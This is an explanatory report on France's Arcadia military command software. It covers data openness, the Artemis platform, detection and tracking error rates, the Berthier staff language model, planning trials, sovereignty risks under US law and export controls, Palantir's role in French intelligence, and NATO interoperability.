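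Companies like to call their products open. Airbus (2026), one of the firms that Justel named, advertises its command software, Fortion Tactical C2, as having "an open architecture" and being fully compatible with French and NATO standards. The description may be accurate, but to confirm it a buyer would have to see the interface documents and watch a competitor's product connect.

Maven accepts data from outside tools, and NATO staff have written their own applications for it, so it is not closed in this sense. For Justel, the difference is who controls the central part of the system, where the data is combined.

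### What openness would require

**Shared interfaces** need a specification that any qualified firm can use without paying a rival, and a test of whether a product complies. Someone other than the competitors should also decide when the specification changes. If one supplier decides, its own products will be ready for each new version on the first day and everyone else's will be late.

Artillery may provide an early test of Justel's promise. Gen. Olivier Coquet, who heads the Army's technical section, described Arcadia in June as a combination of several programmes, including a "kill web" that connects sensors to weapons so that the Army can fire faster. *France prepares Ukraine-inspired ‘kill web’ for battlefield awareness* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that the Army will first build it around Atlas, the artillery system that Thales supplies, and then extend it to "dynamic targeting". Coquet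 said that work was already under way. Desmeulles and Justel had not mentioned a chain from detection to strike, so his account partly fills that gap, although he was describing a project and not a finished function. Because this part of Arcadia starts from one manufacturer's product, the test is whether another company's sensor or fire-control software can join without going through Thales.

**A common data model** is an agreement about what the data means. One program may record "tank, 70% certain, seen at 10:04", while another uses only the labels "confirmed" and "unconfirmed". Even if the two are perfectly connected, someone must decide whether 70% counts as confirmed, and the second program loses the number either way. Engineers usually handle such differences with gateways that translate messages. Thales says that AI assistants can shorten the work of updating gateways but not automate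 it entirely. A common model reduces the need for gateways, but it can make users dependent on one company if that company owns the model or if years of stored data exist only in its format.

For **state ownership of the data** to work in practice, and not just in a contract, the state must be able to export the data in a format that another firm's software can read, along with the labels and corrections that analysts have added. It also needs rights over the AI models that suppliers train on the data. Otherwise a company could return every image but keep the recognition model, which may be more valuable.

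Justel wanted all data to be "shared by everyone, without any notion of exclusive ownership". He cannot have meant that literally, because an allied intelligence report may come with strict limits on who reads it. Presumably he meant that no supplier may withhold data from the forces or from other suppliers who need it. That still leaves open what a supplier may do with the data it receives.

Even a state that gets all of this right can become dependent on one supplier. Officers learn the supplier's software and build their procedures around it, and only a few of the company's engineers understand why the whole system works. A good test, from San Nicolas, is whether the organisation could move to another platform in less than six months without a significant operational loss. Whether Arcadia passes will depend partly on how the state divides the work. La Lettre reports that Thales plans to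 bid on every layer of the system, against several rivals. If one firm won every layer, the interfaces would not become secret, but fewer outsiders would have a reason to check that they work. Open interfaces between programs also do not reduce any dependence on foreign hardware.

Internal German government notes, reported by Politico and relayed in Stanciuc (2026), *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem*, express concern that Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one. According to the notes, Germany will have to exchange information with Arcadia, but this should not "undermine national efforts" to build a German data platform. Exchanging information is a much smaller commitment than running German forces on Arcadia. La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026) adds that Arcadia missed out on European funding because the project seemed too exclusively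 French for now, while the winning projects each included about ten firms from several countries. Any manufacturer may be free to connect, but the ones Justel named in June were French companies and Airbus.

### Artemis, the project underneath

Arcadia builds on Artemis, a data-processing project also written Artemis.IA. Ruitenberg dates Artemis to 2022, when construction of the full system began, but the DGA had started design work in 2017 with competing industrial teams. In 2022 the DGA gave the main contract to Athea, a joint venture between Thales and the French IT group Atos.

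Artemis was meant to collect information from many kinds of source on one platform, where analysts could search it and run AI models on it. Other parts of the forces were already planning to reuse it before Arcadia had a public name. The naval strategy in Cols Bleus, from July 2025, called for the Navy's data systems to use the Artemis architecture in particular, and for ships to share data across a naval force, including for combat algorithms that must react in real time. This is a reasonable sign that the Navy trusted the design, or at least that the ministry wanted everyone on the same one, but it does not show how well Artemis finds things in the data.

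Justel did not specify which parts of Artemis went into Arcadia. The most likely are the tools for taking in, storing and searching data. These would save years of work, but they are designed for analysing data in bulk. They don't solve the problem of the two command posts and the bridge, which requires keeping scattered copies in agreement over bad links. The mesh is probably the least proven part of Arcadia.

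Arcadia's inheritance from Artemis also affects who can connect. Thales helped build Artemis and is now competing for Arcadia, so it knows the foundations better than a newcomer can. The DGA could reduce that advantage by giving every bidder the same interface documents and test data.

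## What the AI does in a headquarters

In June, Ruitenberg called Arcadia "AI-powered", a label that could cover software for at least four tasks. Object detectors find vehicles and other things in images. Tracking software works out which reports concern the same vehicle and places it on the map. Large language models can find and summarise documents, and they can also draft courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff puts to its commander. A headquarters might use all of these in one morning, but they go wrong in different ways. The evidence that Arcadia contains each of them ranges from a general's statement to a guess based on a supplier's speciality.

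### Finding vehicles in images

An object detector draws boxes around the objects it finds in a photograph or video frame, and gives each box a label, such as "tank", and a confidence score. Developers train it on images in which people have marked the objects, so it can be less accurate when snow, a new kind of camouflage net or an unusual camera angle makes objects look different from those in the training images. For this reason, a report by GICAT, the trade association of French land-defence companies, separates accuracy from robustness, according to the summary in Theatrum Belli's *Intelligence artificielle militaire*. A detector that fits its training images too closely can perform well on them but badly in the field. Military images are also scarce, which Thales attributes to secrecy and the small numbers of some types of equipment. Thales fills the gaps partly with simulated data.

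Even a good detector raises many false alarms when few of the objects it examines are military vehicles. Suppose that drones film 10,000 objects in a sector, mostly cars, tractors and sheds, and that 100 of them are military vehicles. The detector finds 95% of the vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

100 × 0.95 = 95 correct detections

9,900 × 0.01 = 99 false alarms

The analyst receives 194 boxes, 49% of them correct, and five vehicles have no box. The 95% that a manufacturer could truthfully advertise is the share of vehicles the detector finds, not the share of its boxes that are correct. In a quieter sector with ten vehicles among the 10,000 objects, the same detector would give nine or ten correct boxes and about 100 false ones. A good result in an exercise area full of armour is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would do in an empty one.

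A second sensor can improve this considerably. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the camera but makes its mistakes independently. If the staff keep only what both sensors flag, they retain about 90 of the 95 correct detections (95 × 0.95) and about one of the 99 false alarms (99 × 0.01). Almost 99% of the remaining boxes are right, but the staff now miss ten vehicles instead of five. If they keep whatever either sensor flags, they miss almost nothing but get about 197 false alarms. The stricter rule makes sense before firing, and the looser one when deciding where to send a drone for a closer look.

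Most of the improvement depends on the sensors making different mistakes, and an enemy will try to fool them at the same time. Thales lists inflatable structures, heat simulators and radio emitters among the ways to deceive a targeting system. If 50 of the 99 false alarms were decoys that fooled both the camera and the radar, the stricter rule would leave about 50 false alarms instead of one, and only 64% of the boxes would be right.

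The main sign that Arcadia contains an object detector is Safran.AI's involvement. According to Theatrum Belli, the company's ODIN products detect and identify objects in drone video. That makes it more plausible that Arcadia has a detector, but it doesn't show that it does, or how often such a detector would make mistakes.

### From many reports to one map

Tracking software takes in detections, radar echoes and patrol reports, each with a position, a time and a margin of error. It should produce one map symbol for each real vehicle, along with the path it has taken.

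Thales uses a Kalman filter for this. The filter predicts where a vehicle should be now from its last known position and speed. It then compares the prediction with a new report and estimates a position between the two, closer to whichever is more precise. If a tank was driving north at 30 km/h at 10:00, it should be 2 km farther on at 10:04. A 10:04 report of a tank 1.9 km up the road is probably about the same tank, but a report of one 6 km up the road isn't, unless the first report was badly wrong.

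When two tanks are 150 metres apart and a report is accurate only to within 300 metres, the software can't reliably tell which tank the report concerns. It may merge the two, which removes a tank from the map, or count a second sighting of one tank as a new vehicle, which makes the enemy look stronger than it is.

Thales is developing software that groups tracked tanks into platoons, follows each platoon through gaps in sensor coverage and uses a store of background knowledge to infer the enemy's probable intentions. Errors at each stage carry over to the next. As a hypothetical example, if detection, grouping and inference were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). An officer who sees only an arrow marked "probable attack" can't tell which stage to doubt.

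Some evidence suggests that Arcadia does at least part of this work. TNW's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* (2026) describes it as using AI to pull battlefield data into a single operational picture, which is more than either general said in the spring. But this is a journalist's summary, and it could mean that software matches the reports automatically, or only that several feeds appear on one screen while officers do the matching.

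### Berthier, the Army's language model

French officials have said more about language models. According to the full text that UNDEF reposted, Justel said the Army had developed its own large language model for staff officers, called Berthier, the name of Napoleon's chief of staff, who turned the emperor's decisions into written orders. He said its tasks were synthesising information, retrieving operational data and helping to draft proposed courses of action.

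The June report does not specify the model's technical basis, the machines it runs on or how many officers use it. "Its own" could mean that the Army trained a model from scratch, but that is unlikely, because training one takes enormous amounts of text and computing power and good models already exist. The Army could instead have trained an existing model further on military documents (fine-tuning), or connected an unmodified model to its files.

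Mistral AI would be the obvious source of an existing model, though its link to Berthier is a guess. It is one of Arcadia's partners, it publishes models that anyone can download and run on their own machines, and it has an agreement with the ministry. Thierry lists naval mission planning among the uses of that partnership.

Fine-tuning can teach a model the Army's abbreviations and the layout of an order, but not a brigade's current position. A model that retrieves operational data, as Justel says Berthier does, must therefore have some connection to current reports.

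Berthier is easy to confuse with GenIAl.intradef, the ministry's general-purpose AI platform, which opened to civilian and military staff in early 2025. The platform offers a chatbot and help with drafting, translation and summaries, all on the ministry's internal network (Ministère des Armées, 2025). According to a ministry statement, a data and AI centre in the ministry's administrative branch built it with the general staff and the DGA. Opexnews reports that the platform runs on a military cloud called C1DR and connects to the Artemis family of tools.

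Berthier may share some of this technology. But GenIAl is for everyday office work, and the "DR" in the cloud's name presumably stands for *diffusion restreinte*, a marking for sensitive material below the secret level. A corps's live positions and next-day plans would normally need more protection, so if Berthier handles them, it probably runs outside that cloud.

Whether the model can run in the field depends partly on its size. A model with 24 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, needs 48 GB of memory, which one or two good graphics cards can provide. A model with 600 billion parameters needs 1,200 GB, which requires a rack of specialised equipment with enough power and cooling to run it. Engineers can compress models, but this reduces their quality somewhat. A forward command post that has lost its link to Lille would therefore have to use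 a smaller, usually weaker model or work without one.

### How an answer from the files goes wrong

Suppose an officer asks how much fuel the 2nd Brigade has. In the usual design, a search tool picks out a few passages from the brigade's reports, and a language model uses them to write an answer.

The search can fail before the model writes anything. If it returns the 06:00 report, which gives 60%, but misses the 11:00 report, which gives 35%, the answer will be fluent and match its source but still be wrong. On a split network, the later report may not have reached the local hub.

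The model can also add something that is in none of the passages. The GICAT report warns that generative AI, though useful for writing summaries, can "hallucinate" in this way. A less obvious error is leaving out a source's uncertainty. For example, a patrol might report engine noise, "possibly tracked vehicles", and the summary might mention tanks. Once that summary is summarized again at corps level, readers can't tell that the patrol only heard engines.

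Thales wants models to show the sources behind an answer and to give a reliable confidence score. Sources help an officer catch facts the model invented or doubts it left out, because the officer can check the original report. They help much less with the fuel question, because the officer would open the 06:00 report, find 60%, and have no reason to suspect there was a later one unless the software also displayed the age of the data.

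### Where software fits into a planning method

French Army staffs plan with a method called MEDOT. Thales describes it as one of the processes a command system has to support, and says such planning depends on determining an effect to achieve. French officers call this the *effet majeur*, which is what the force must achieve at a certain time and place for the mission to succeed.

Suppose a division has orders to stop an enemy brigade from crossing a river before noon on Thursday. In outline, its staff would go through these steps:

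1. They study the orders from above to find out what the division must do and may not do. A language model suits this step well, because the documents are long and the answers are in them. But if it misses a restriction, such as a town the division may not shell, every later step will start from the same mistake.

2. They study the ground, the enemy and their own forces. A language model can collect strengths and fuel levels from reports. Other software is better for the ground: Thales's tool colours a map according to how easily each type of unit can cross it.

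3. They work out what the enemy might do. Software can suggest likely intentions from the enemy's doctrine and present movements. An enemy who departs from the doctrine is harder to predict, for software and staff alike.

4. They settle on the effect, for instance destroying the enemy's bridging equipment before the tanks reach the water, and sketch two or three ways to achieve it. This is where Berthier's third task belongs.

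5. They play each option against the enemy's likely moves. A simulator is the better tool here, because it keeps count of distances, ammunition and losses.

6. They compare the options, and the commander chooses. Thales has a tool called MYRIAD that records how a decision-maker weighs competing aims, such as keeping two drones in reserve or finishing a mission 30 minutes sooner. It then shows how much each aim contributed to an option's score. Planners used it to allocate drones in the REPMUS exercise in 2024.

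7. They write the orders. A language model can produce the first draft, and Thales's software can propose a short order that amends an existing plan. A wrong map reference at this stage goes straight to the troops.

Berthier's three tasks fit steps 1, 2 and 4 best, and perhaps step 7. These steps are a useful share of the work, much of it tedious.

Language models are least dependable when a plan has to be physically possible. A model may produce a well-written plan that sends 57-tonne tanks over a bridge that can bear only 40 tonnes. Safran's ORTAC, which Theatrum Belli describes as a tool for planning the coordinated movement of several units, relies partly on constraint programming, which searches only for plans that satisfy a list of rules. If the list includes the bridge's limit, the software routes the tanks another way. But it can't write a readable explanation of the commander's purpose,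 so it would be sensible to have a language model draft the plan and a planner of this type check it. Justel did not say whether Berthier's drafts go through any such check.

### What trials have found

Most of the French figures come from companies that sell the software. According to Theatrum Belli's summary of the report by GICAT, an industry group, a headquarters of ten operators using Anticipe, a Thales assistant, rivalled NATO's Brunssum headquarters, with its thousand or so operators, during NATO's Steadfast Jupiter exercise in October 2023. Thales helped write the report. The summary doesn't include which tasks both headquarters performed or who judged them. This comparison has the same hundredfold ratio as the one between Maven and the 2003 targeting cell, and the same weaknesses. GICAT also speaks of cutting the decision cycle from 24 hours to a few minutes, but as an objective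 rather than a result.

Comand AI, a French start-up founded in 2023, says its planning software, Prevail, makes military decisions four times faster and produces operational plans in minutes. Opexnews reports that the French Army has tested it at Saumur, but does not describe the test. Faster drafting alone may not make decisions four times faster. If a planning cycle takes ten hours and drafting takes two of them, instant drafting would still leave eight hours of work. To cut the cycle to two and a half hours, the software would also have to shorten the analysis, wargaming and checking.

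Officers are already learning to use such tools. *Adieu les PPT, bonjour l’IA* (Leroy, 2026) describes the Operational Command Academy, which the French training company DCI has run since 2025. In some of its 80 courses, officers use AI to process orders, analyse terrain and compare options, with software from Comand AI, Thales, Airbus, LVCim and Safran.AI. The companies use the officers' comments to improve their products. The courses provide no comparison with a staff working by hand, but they show that three of Arcadia's four named partners have command software that officers can already try.

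American experiments have produced more informative numbers. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series called DASH, which tested battle managers and companies' software on the same problems. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said that September that people had produced three courses of action in 16 minutes, and the software ten in about eight seconds. Not all of the software's plans were viable, and some of the errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that didn't suit the weather. In a later round, according to the Air Force, the best software gave viable answers 97% of the time, while people working without it took about 19 minutes and gave viable answers 48% of the time.

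These results suggest that planning software can be useful, but they transfer poorly to Berthier. The round that Claude described tested a narrow task, matching available weapons to targets, which a company can solve with either conventional optimisation or a language model. A corps plan covers several divisions over days, and its flaws may not show until the second day. The 97% is also the result for the best software in the trial, not the average.

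A 2024 experiment by Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory is closer to Berthier's drafting task. They had a version of GPT-4 write courses of action for a battle in a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II, then ran them in the game. The language model produced sound plans faster than systems trained by trial and error on the same scenario. However, it worked from tidy game data rather than the late and contradictory reports that a staff receives in the field.

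Drafting speed may matter less than these experiments suggest. If an officer needs five minutes to check a course of action properly, checking ten takes 50 minutes, about three times as long as the people in the Air Force trial needed to write three of their own. The staff save time only if they check fewer drafts or check them less carefully, and less careful checking risks over-reliance on the machine's advice.

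Exercise Orion 26 gave France a good opportunity to collect its own figures. Ebbutt reports in *French Army tests new C2 approach during Exercise ‘Orion 26'* that the exercise tested new command technology and concepts for the 1st Army Corps and the 1st Division. But the armed forces have not published how long their staffs took to plan with and without the new tools, or how many of Berthier's drafts the staffs had to correct.

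## What makes a military AI system sovereign

Neither Desmeulles nor Justel defined the sovereignty they promised. According to Ruitenberg, Desmeulles told reporters that France wanted "to remain sovereign" and that this was an area "where we are strong". Sales brochures often use "sovereign" to mean little more than that the supplier is French.

A stricter and more useful definition is that a system is sovereign if its owner can use, change and maintain it without the consent of a foreign state or company. Most systems are only partly sovereign by that standard. For example, a French map program may well run on an American chip. One amendment before the Assemblée nationale proposed that the armed forces prefer national or European products that guarantee control of data, infrastructure and algorithms. Those criteria cover much of the definition, but they leave out the people who know how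 to repair the software and the laws that bind the supplier.

### Who could interfere with each layer

| Layer | Who could cut it off | Who could read it | Who could change it | Public facts about Arcadia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A company that hosts it | Anyone with the encryption keys | Anyone with permission to write to the database | The Army has its own data hubs; nobody has said who holds the keys |
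| Software | A supplier that ends the licence or the updates | A supplier whose program sends reports home | Whoever writes the updates | Suppliers are French firms and Airbus; rights to the source code undisclosed |
| AI models | A company that runs the model on its own servers | The same company, which sees every question | Whoever retrains the model | Mistral AI takes part; where the models run is undisclosed |
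| Computing hardware | A chip maker, or its government, that refuses new deliveries | Someone who exploits a hidden flaw | Whoever supplies the chips' built-in software | Origin of the hubs' chips undisclosed |
| Legal jurisdiction | A government that bans exports | A court that orders a supplier to hand over data | A government that puts pressure on a supplier | Suppliers answer to French law, and some also do business in the United States |
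| Skills | A company that withdraws its engineers | Engineers with access to live data | The same engineers | Division of work between the state and the firms undisclosed |

If Berthier sent its queries to a model on a company's servers, the company could cut off access immediately. Nobody can take back a copy that the forces keep on their own machines, though after a cut-off it would become outdated over several years.

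Command software goes out of date quickly. A permanent licence lets an army keep running a program, but to change it the army needs the source code, the tools that turn the code into a working program, and people who understand both. If new versions came every 90 days, the pace of Maven's early development, a customer that lost its updates would be about four versions behind after a year.

An embargo on chips would hurt France's next generation of models long before it stopped the current models from running, because hardware fails slowly. If an army owned 1,000 graphics cards, lost 5% of the working ones each year and couldn't buy more, it would still have about 857 after three years (1,000 × 0.95³).

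According to La Lettre, Thales built a contender for Arcadia in five months. This suggests France has engineers with the necessary skills, but they work for Thales. The state's own specialists at AMIAD also have to cover every other defence AI project.

### What the CLOUD Act reaches

Arguments about American software in Europe often focus on the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2018. The Act settled a dispute in which Microsoft argued that an American warrant didn't extend to emails it stored in Ireland. Under the Act, a provider subject to US law must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

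The Act is narrower than its reputation:

- It applies to companies that carry messages, or that store or process data for the public. A company that sells a program and never holds the customer's data has nothing to hand over.
- It gives investigators no new kind of order. To read the content of messages they normally need a warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause of a crime. The Pentagon cannot use it to browse an ally's war plans.
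- It does not oblige a provider to decrypt data. If only the customer has the key, the provider can deliver nothing but scrambled text.
- It gives nobody the power to alter a foreign customer's software or switch it off.

In other respects the Act is broader than many people assume. Its reach depends on whether American courts have authority over a company and whether the company controls the data, so a French firm with a large American business may fall within it. A provider can object that disclosure would break foreign law, but the Act's procedure for such objections covers only countries that have signed an agreement with Washington, such as the United Kingdom. For other countries, a provider has to rely on the courts' general willingness to weigh foreign interests.

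American intelligence agencies work under laws other than the CLOUD Act, chiefly the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can also compel a provider to help. They can also hack systems, so the CLOUD Act is only one of the ways the United States could gain access to data.

In practice, the French forces protect Arcadia's data by running the system on their own hubs and holding the encryption keys themselves. This matters more than a supplier's nationality. If Thales or Mistral kept copies of French data, for instance to improve a model, an American court might try to obtain them through the company's American business, but it could not do so if the company kept no copies. The same reasoning applies to NATO, whose version of Maven holds its data in NATO's own data centres, provided that Palantir's staff cannot access the data without permission.

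### What export controls reach

Export controls concern the supply of goods, software and know-how. The United States has two main sets of rules.

The US State Department's arms rules (ITAR) cover items on a munitions list, along with related technical data and support. A foreign buyer needs American consent to pass such an item on or to use it for something the licence doesn't allow. The restriction still applies when a listed part is built into a foreign product, however small the part. In 2018 the US government held up a French sale to Egypt by refusing to release an American component in the Scalp cruise missile.

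The Commerce Department's rules (EAR) cover civilian goods with military uses, including advanced chips. A foreign product generally falls under them when controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, with stricter limits for some items and destinations. Suppose France sells an ally a data hub for €100,000. The hub would normally stay below the threshold with €20,000 of controlled American chips inside, but exceed it with €30,000. A single €50 part from the US munitions list would subject the sale to State Department rules, whatever the total American content. Some products made with American technology fall under the Commerce rules even without American parts, which is how the US can control chips made in Taiwan.

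These rules govern transfers, so they can block resale, spare parts, updates and help from engineers. They do not let anyone read a customer's data or disable a chip already in a French server. They don't apply to products made without American content or technology, and they mostly exempt software that anyone can download freely.

American export controls would probably affect France first when it tries to sell Arcadia abroad. Justel said France planned to propose the system to European partners, according to UNDEF. If the hubs contain controlled American parts, Washington could have a say in those sales, though it would have little say over the hubs France already owns.

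### The French argument

The case that French officers make for Arcadia has four steps:

1. Command software is too important to depend on another state.
2. The United States, or an American company, could withhold it or alter it.
3. A French system removes that risk.
4. The gain is worth the cost and the delay.

Gen. Fabien Mandon, the chief of the defence staff, argued before deputies on 9 April 2026 that military AI was too important for France to depend on another state. He ruled out integrating Maven into the French system because it would mean giving up part of France's sovereignty. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 48* (2026) also records his alternative, Artemis.IA, which the military intelligence directorate was already using. In October, Boursorama quoted the chief of the defence staff as saying that the mastery of data would be central to sovereignty and that France could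 not rely on China or the United States for it.

One objection is that France already relies on American technology for important things, so perhaps its military staffs could rely on American software too. Mandon himself described France's airborne radar planes as dependent on American systems. In another amendment before the Assemblée nationale, the left-wing party La France insoumise said that France depended on Palantir through both NATO's Maven and its own domestic intelligence service.

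But command software holds more than a radar picture, including what the commander knows, what he intends and which of his units are short of ammunition. Mandon told deputies that Washington had not warned France before its operation in Iran, and that French services had anticipated it through their own analysis. A country that analysed its intelligence on an ally's software might find it harder to monitor that ally. This argument seems persuasive for plans and intelligence, but much less so for a program that counts fuel trucks. France is also replacing the radar planes with Swedish ones, so it isn't treating that dependence as harmless either.

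**Washington or a company could withhold or alter military AI software.** Mandon said many of his European counterparts were less confident than before in the American commitment to their security, and that American officers were warning Europeans to prepare. He was talking mostly about troops and priorities, though, and the United States could withdraw soldiers from Europe and still sell it software.

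Other cases show more clearly that a military can lose access to technology it doesn't control. In March 2025, the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been providing during the war with Russia. *Robotisation du champ de bataille*, a paper by students at the Paris School of Economic Warfare (EGE), notes that SpaceX disabled Starlink satellite terminals used by Russian forces in February 2026. This shows that a company can disconnect an army remotely. A foreign customer that relied on Claude would also have had no say in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

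Palantir says its customers stay in control. When the French domestic intelligence service extended its contract in December 2025, the company stressed that the French authorities strictly limited the scope of its work, according to Theatrum Belli's *La DGSI quitte Palantir pour ChapsVision et sa plateforme ArgonOS*. Palantir also has a commercial reason not to cut off an ally, since doing so would frighten all the others, and there appears to be no public case of it doing this.

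This addresses the fear that Palantir reads its customers' data, but only partly addresses the fear of losing the service. A customer with its own servers could probably keep using the last version it received but not repair it. The Next Web reports that Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, defended the company by comparing Germany's refusal to consider it to talk of witchcraft and saying that the software had proved itself in battle. Even if that is true, it does not affect who controls the updates.

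The fear of secret alteration has the least evidence to support it. Such alteration is technically possible, because an update can change how software ranks targets or which reports it shows first, and even a customer who tests each update may miss a subtle change. But there is no public evidence that anyone has done this to Maven.

A French system shifts only some of the risk of depending on foreign suppliers, and chips are the clearest example of what remains. *L'Europe face au tournant de la DefTech* (Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2026), a paper for the French think tank Ifri, goes further and says that Europe depends totally on outsiders for platforms, infrastructure and de facto standards. That is an overstatement, since French military intelligence already uses Artemis, a French platform, but French applications do usually run on top of foreign technology.

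France gains leverage over the supplier. It can take Thales to court, requisition its services in a crisis and block a foreign takeover, none of which it could do to Palantir in the United States. Germany gets no such benefit. According to TNW, the German government wrote in internal notes that Arcadia's data and technology come exclusively from French defence companies. It counted Airbus among them, although the German state owns about a tenth of Airbus. Despite that stake, a German general running Arcadia would need French consent for many changes.

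**Independence from American systems is worth the delay and a possibly weaker system.** Lausson's report on the armed forces' September presentation is headlined "I think we must refuse to depend on American solutions". The principle is clear, but following it means that Arcadia will enter service at least eighteen months after NATO's Maven was ready, and it may be the weaker system. A senior NATO commander told Politico that Maven had no real European alternative.

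The choice resembles buying insurance. Let *p* be the chance that France loses an American system just when a crisis makes it necessary, *L* the damage if that happens and France has nothing of its own, and *d* the damage from fighting the same crisis with a weaker French system when the American one would have worked. The French system is the better choice if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *d*

If *p* is 5%, Arcadia is justified only if losing the American system would be more than 19 times as bad as making do with the weaker one. At 20%, the threshold falls to four times. People who agree on the technical questions can therefore still disagree about Arcadia, because they trust Washington to different degrees. Arcadia's quality also matters to the sovereignty argument, because if it turns out nearly as good as Maven, *d* is small and even a slight doubt about the Americans is enough to justify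 it.

A cheaper policy would be to use Maven every day and keep a simple French system in reserve, which would reduce *L*. But staffs are bad at using software they never practise with, and all the data would be in Maven when the crisis came. In June, Justel asked whether France should adopt Maven "blindly" or look for other solutions, but he did not reject it outright. He also said that European partners had told him they took Maven for lack of a choice and would go for a European alternative if somebody built one. This is his account of private conversations, and such remarks do not commit the partners to anything.

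### The classified supercomputer

The ministry's supercomputer shows how far France accepts foreign parts. When Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, announced the project in June 2024, he said it was "unthinkable" to run AI on potentially classified material in a network that wasn't completely secure (Ruitenberg, 2024, *France preps Europe’s fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI*). French defence companies would also be able to use the machine.

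The result is ASGARD, which has run since September 2025. According to RSIS's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), the American company Hewlett-Packard designed it, using graphics chips from Nvidia, another American company. The French telecoms group Orange manages the software layer, and France fully controls the operation. The French manufacturer Atos competed for the contract and lost, but its large machines also use American chips, so choosing it would still have left France reliant on them.

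France has protected the data well against being read by outsiders. An American company that built the machine but doesn't run it holds no French files, so a US court could demand little from it under the CLOUD Act. The chips could still contain a hidden flaw, but an attacker would need a way to get the data out of a closed network.

France depends on the United States for hardware. Washington could refuse to supply spare parts or the next generation of chips, and no European company makes an equivalent. France would keep the models it has already trained on ASGARD, since each is a file that engineers can copy to another machine. According to RSIS, the ministry acknowledges this dependence and is responding with strict data security when it deals with foreign companies and, in the long run, European hardware. RSIS calls the result "bounded sovereignty", which also seems a fair description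 of what Arcadia can realistically achieve.

### Ten years of Palantir in French intelligence

The experience of the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service, is the best evidence of what happens when a French security service depends on Palantir and then tries to stop using it. The DGSI belongs to the Interior Ministry and has no connection to Arcadia.

The terrorist attacks of 2015 showed that French services were bad at combining information from separate systems. At the end of 2016 the DGSI chose Palantir's Gotham software because there was no French product (Journal du Net, *ChapsVision*, 2026). In December 2025 the agency extended the contract for three years. Six months later Lecornu, by then prime minister, announced that the French company ChapsVision would replace Palantir (Stanciuc, *France's intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival*, 2026).

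Theatrum Belli reconciles the two decisions by explaining the extension as a way to keep the service running until the changeover was complete. Großwald's *France's DGSI Drops Palantir for ChapsVision After a US AI-Access Restriction* (2026) attributes the switch to an American order that restricted access to AI for allies as well as adversaries, but the DGSI was already preparing to leave in December. Such an order may still have strengthened the case for leaving or affected the timing of the announcement.

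France has chosen ChapsVision to replace Palantir at the DGSI, but some reports have overstated how far the switch has progressed. The Next Web wrote in the summer that France had "already dropped" Palantir, yet on 31 August Journal du Net still expected ChapsVision to equip the DGSI "in the coming months". Baba Aissa (2026), in *Validée sur le papier, pas encore sur le terrain*, expected the transition to take years. Palantir's contract allows the two systems to overlap until late 2028, twelve years after the DGSI first picked Gotham.

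Palantir can point out that, as far as the public knows, it neither cut off the service nor misused the agency's data in a decade. Arcadia's supporters can answer that leaving took so long because for years there was no alternative, and that Maven would be harder to remove from an army than Gotham from one agency. ChapsVision may become just as hard to leave, since the state has now given it both parts of a programme meant to equip several ministries.

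### French companies with foreign shareholders

Mistral AI, one of Arcadia's named partners, is a French company with foreign shareholders. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in September 2025, with about 11%, and its American investors include Nvidia. A minority shareholder can't order the company to switch off a system used by a French military headquarters, but it may influence the company's strategy. A sale of the whole company could put its engineers under foreign management.

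Under French law, an investor from outside Europe needs government approval to take control of a French company in a sensitive field such as defence, or to pass 25% of its voting rights. A larger French group may also buy a promising start-up, as Safran did in 2024 with the image-analysis company Preligens, which it renamed Safran.AI. This keeps the technology French but leaves fewer independent suppliers.

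For the armed forces, the terms of the contract probably matter more than who owns the supplier. If the forces hold the model, the source code and the right to hire someone else to maintain them, they can keep the system running when the supplier changes owner. Without those rights, the bankruptcy of even an entirely French supplier could leave them with a system they can't maintain.

### Measuring dependence

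The EGE students propose replacing the general argument about sovereignty with a score, calculated every six months for Arcadia and two robotics programmes, DROIDE and Pendragon. The score would be the share of each programme's software, cloud services and components that neither France nor Europe controls. It would go to the DGA or to the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN). A programme that scored above a set threshold would have to pass a sovereignty review before entering service.

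Their scoring method multiplies the probability of a risk by the square of its severity, each on a scale of one to five. They give foreign technological dependence in general a four for probability and a five for severity:

4 × 5² = 100, out of a maximum of 125

Squaring the severity ranks rare disasters above frequent nuisances, which is sensible for defence. But the four and the five are judgements, and lowering the severity by one point would cut the score from 100 to 64. A supplier or a general with a deadline would have a strong reason to argue for the lower severity.

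Counting foreign components has a different weakness, because it gives every component the same weight. If a hub has 200 kinds of component and only the graphics card is American, the foreign share is 0.5%, yet the hub may not be able to run its AI models at all without that card. The students also count European parts as safe, but Berlin's worries about Arcadia show that Europeans don't always consider one another's suppliers safe.

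The ministry would benefit from recording, for each part, how long Arcadia would keep working after a cut-off and how long France would need to find a replacement. If the graphics cards would last three years and a European substitute would take five, the ministry would know it had a two-year gap to cover and could start by buying spares.

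## Interoperability with NATO and with Maven

A French corps in a major war would fight alongside allies. Four of the five divisional headquarters under Desmeulles in Orion 26 were foreign, and the headquarters above a corps would normally belong to NATO, which runs Maven. Arcadia therefore has to exchange data with software that France didn't choose.

Gen. Dominique Luzeaux, a French officer working on digital transformation at a NATO command in Norfolk, Virginia, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry in March 2026. He said the French ministry does not use Maven, but French forces under NATO command would use NATO's tools. He also said member nations bring at least 90% of the alliance's capabilities, while NATO's common funds pay for links between them where necessary (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 7*, 2026).

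### Connecting, understanding and acting

Interoperability has three levels. Two systems can connect if data sent from one reaches the other. They share meaning if the receiving system interprets the data as the sender intended. Their staffs can act together if the receiving officers trust the information and have agreed on what to do with it.

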